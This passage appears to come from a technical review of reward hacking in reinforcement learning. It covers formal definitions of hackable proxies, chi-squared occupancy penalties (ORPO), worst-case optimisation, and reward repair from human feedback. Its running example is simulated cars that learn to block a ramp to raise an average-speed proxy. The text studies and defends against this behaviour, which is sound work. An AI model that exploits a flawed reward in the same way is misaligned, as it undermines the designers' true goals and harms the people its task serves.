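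$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such policies exist, the pair of reward functions is unhackable, and optimising the proxy can never reduce the true return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can only clean a room or leave it, because ignoring one room out of three cannot reverse any comparison between two sets of rooms.

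This safety disappears when the robot can act at random, as reinforcement learning policies usually do. If it cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, it earns 0.6 on average under both rewards. If it always cleans only the kitchen, it earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The first policy therefore scores higher under the proxy, even though the second is better for the owner.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Across all policies that choose actions probabilistically, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The proof treats expected return as a sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward for that action. Because probabilities can change by any small amount, these frequencies can shift slightly in every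 direction the environment allows. Unless one of those two conditions holds, some small shift raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. Such shifts remain possible even among policies that are close to optimal under the proxy, so considering only those policies doesn't help.

The exception is a finite list of policies, for which Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the frequencies of the listed policies must not all lie on one line. The condition is needed because, with only two policies, any second reward ranks them in the same order, reverses them or treats them as equal, so every proxy is either perfect or useless. The 2026 paper also extends the impossibility result to agents that train in a learned model of their environment,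 where they can exploit errors in the model like errors in the reward. It finds no counterpart there to the exception for finite lists.

The definition is too strict to separate good proxies from bad ones. Practically every reward for a simulated driver or pedestrian would count as hackable, including the proxies that did no harm in the 2022 experiments. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, since training may never get near the policies that the proxy ranks wrongly. They recommend limiting the set of possible policies or the amount of optimisation, and checking a trained policy before using it.

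### A proxy that works for ordinary driving

Laidlaw and colleagues start from the idea that designers choose a proxy by imagining ordinary behaviour and picking a measure that usually correlates with what they want. In ordinary traffic, for example, high average speeds correlate with short commutes.

To make this precise, they choose a base policy that represents ordinary behaviour. A reward $\tilde R$ is a correlated proxy for the true reward $R$ if the two have a positive correlation $r$ over the states and actions that occur under the base policy:

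$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - \tilde m}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R - m}{\sigma}\right] > 0$$

Here $\tilde m$ and $m$ are the average rewards under the base policy, and $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$ are their standard deviations. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The definition of a proxy excludes absurd choices, such as the negative of the true reward, but allows the proxy and true reward to differ by any amount in situations the base policy never reaches.

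In the traffic task, the base policy was a standard model of human driving, and average speed clearly correlated with commute time under it. Cars trained with average speed as the reward blocked the ramp, and the true reward fell far below that of human driving.

The correlation between the proxy and the true reward depends heavily on whose driving the designer examines. Pan and colleagues also computed correlations over whole runs of their learned policies, and the velocity proxy at the merge was the only one with a negative correlation in the four environments they tested. The other harmful proxies they checked were positively correlated with the true reward even after training. A designer who looks only at ordinary traffic would find nothing wrong with mean velocity, and even a positive correlation in the trained policy's own behaviour does not guarantee that a proxy is harmless.

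Under this definition, whether an agent is hacking also depends on the base policy. A car that exploits a flaw isn't hacking if it still produces even slightly shorter commutes than human drivers do, and a poor base policy makes it easier for an agent to avoid being classed as hacking.

### How far a policy can safely move

The correlation says nothing about states the base policy never reaches, so the obvious remedy is to keep the new policy away from them. Laidlaw and colleagues proved how much protection this gives. Let $g$ be the new policy's gain in average proxy reward over the base policy, in standard deviations. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then at least

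$$\frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

$\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy changes the frequency of each state-action pair. It is the average of $\mu_{\text{new}}/\mu_{\text{base}} - 1$ over the new policy's behaviour, where $\mu$ is the frequency of a pair under each policy.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the new policy gains one standard deviation in proxy reward. If $\chi^2$ is 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If the policy needs a larger change in behaviour for the same gain, so that $\chi^2$ is 4, the lower bound is −0.25 standard deviations, and the true reward could fall. The training objective, which follows from this formula, is the proxy return minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The penalty is weaker when the correlation is stronger.

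The chi-squared divergence penalises behaviour that is rare under the base policy much more than the KL divergence does. Suppose cars stand still on the ramp 0.1% of the time under the base policy and 10% of the time under the new one, with all other behaviour in the same proportions as before. The chi-squared divergence is then about 9.8 and the KL divergence 0.37. If standing still were ten times rarer under the base policy, the chi-squared divergence would rise to about 100, but the KL divergence would rise only to 0.60.

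### States visited and actions chosen

The KL penalty that kept simulated drivers close to recorded ones compares the actions two policies would choose in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this can miss the consequences of many small changes. In the diabetes task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the states visited directly penalizes the abnormal blood sugar. Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in every environment, however it is scaled.

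Action probabilities are easy to compare because both policies output them, but state frequencies have to be estimated. The method, called ORPO, trains a discriminator to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's, much as *AMP* trains one to distinguish simulated motion from recorded motion. The agent loses more reward the more confidently the discriminator attributes a state and action to the new policy.

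The table gives the true reward in the traffic task, in thousands. For each penalty, it is the median of five training runs at the best strength.

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Proxy only | −57.38 |
| Base policy (human driving model) | −2.28 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states | −2.18 |
| KL penalty on states | −1.34 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 |
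| KL penalty on states and actions together | −1.25 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions together | −1.15 |
| True reward itself | −0.93 |

Without a penalty, the result was 25 times worse than human driving. The best penalty closed 84% of the gap between human driving and training on the true reward. But a chi-squared penalty on actions alone closed 73%, so looking at states makes only a modest difference in traffic. One possible reason is that a car standing on a clear ramp fails to accelerate at every step where a human driver would, so a penalty on actions applies each time.

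Penalising only states, not actions, did worse than the general argument suggests. The chi-squared version barely improved on human driving, and the KL version varied enormously between runs. The proof covers state-only penalties if the reward doesn't depend on the action, but the traffic reward does, because it includes acceleration.

The other environments support the argument better. In the diabetes task, penalties on actions (−74.8 and −73.4) did not improve on the base policy (−72.6), while the chi-squared penalty on states and actions reached −47.6. Penalties on actions also did not meaningfully improve results in the epidemic task.

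All these figures use the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward for each method. A designer who has only the proxy could not choose the strength that way. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested a range of strengths. The chi-squared and state-based penalties tended to work over a wider range than the penalties on actions.

### Worst cases and better discriminators

Liu and colleagues tested ORPO again and found that its policies still visited states and actions that the base policy never reached. In theory the penalty there should be enormous, but the discriminator received only a few updates in each round of training and did not learn to recognise these cases. Training the discriminator more thoroughly reduced the visits considerably, so the weakness was partly due to the implementation.

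They also changed the objective. Many different true rewards could have the same correlation with a given proxy, and their method trains the policy for the worst of them. If the rewards are in standard deviations, the true gain in the worst case is

$$r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

The first part is the share of the true reward that the proxy captures. The second is the most that the policy can lose on what the proxy leaves out. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8 and a gain of 1, the new formula guarantees 0.8 when $\chi^2$ is 1, compared with 0.5 under the earlier formula. When $\chi^2$ is 4, both formulas allow a loss of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The new formula can guarantee more because it doesn't penalise the change in behaviour that the proxy gain requires.

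Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than ORPO in traffic and the other tasks, with similar results on the original true reward. The better worst-case results are partly expected, since their method optimises the worst case directly. They had to leave out runs that reached states the base policy never visits, because the worst case there has no limit. In traffic, this exclusion probably favoured ORPO, which reached such states more often.

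A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known terms. It shows the designer which weights would make the trained policy look worst, and so which terms of the proxy need attention. This version lost some of its advantage when the proxy lacked a term in the true reward, which was the fault in the original traffic reward.

The method still requires choosing a value for the correlation, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to find the best one. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic.

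### Repairing the proxy

A penalty for leaving the base policy also limits how much the agent can improve. In the epidemic task, the best penalty in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments closed only 21% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) therefore addresses cases where no good base policy exists. Its method still uses a reference policy, but mainly for comparison, to help find mistakes in the reward.

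Their method keeps the faulty proxy and learns a correction to add to it:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Let people compare its behaviour with that of the reference policy.
3. Adjust the correction to fit their choices, and start again.

If the proxy already ranks a pair of behaviours as people do, the method is designed to leave the reward for both unchanged. If the proxy ranks them wrongly, the method favours lowering the reward for the worse behaviour over raising it for the better one. At the merge, this would mean lowering the reward when a car blocks the ramp, while leaving the reward for high speeds in normal traffic unchanged. The method starts from the assumption that most exploits come from rewarding bad behaviour too much, and relaxes that assumption as training continues.

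On the tasks from 2022, the repaired rewards led to policies as good as or better than those from every other method tested, and repairing a reward took substantially fewer comparisons than learning one from scratch. A formula based on the true reward supplied the comparisons instead of people, who might not notice a blocked ramp in a busy scene.

Writing a better proxy at the start is also hard. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, asked a language model to write rewards for epidemic control, insulin and autonomous cars on a highway. Even with an extremely detailed description of the true reward, the model often wrote a reward no better aligned with the true one than a reward written without any description. Their method uses language models to propose the terms, then learns each term's weight from choices between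 imagined outcomes, such as few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown or more cases under milder rules. The resulting rewards agreed more closely with the true one.

They measured agreement using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient on 500 runs recorded while a policy was training on the true reward. Because that training did not reward exploiting flaws in the new reward, the runs may contain few exploits like the blocked ramp. A reward could score well on them and still fail once an agent optimises it.

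*When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) uses a language model to improve policies on the same traffic, epidemic and diabetes tasks. On the traffic and diabetes tasks, it substantially outperformed the best policy that reinforcement learning found with the same number of samples. The language model might find the blocked-ramp solution sooner than a larger network would, or its knowledge of real roads might lead it to avoid that solution. Comparing the rewards the two methods earn cannot show which of these happens.
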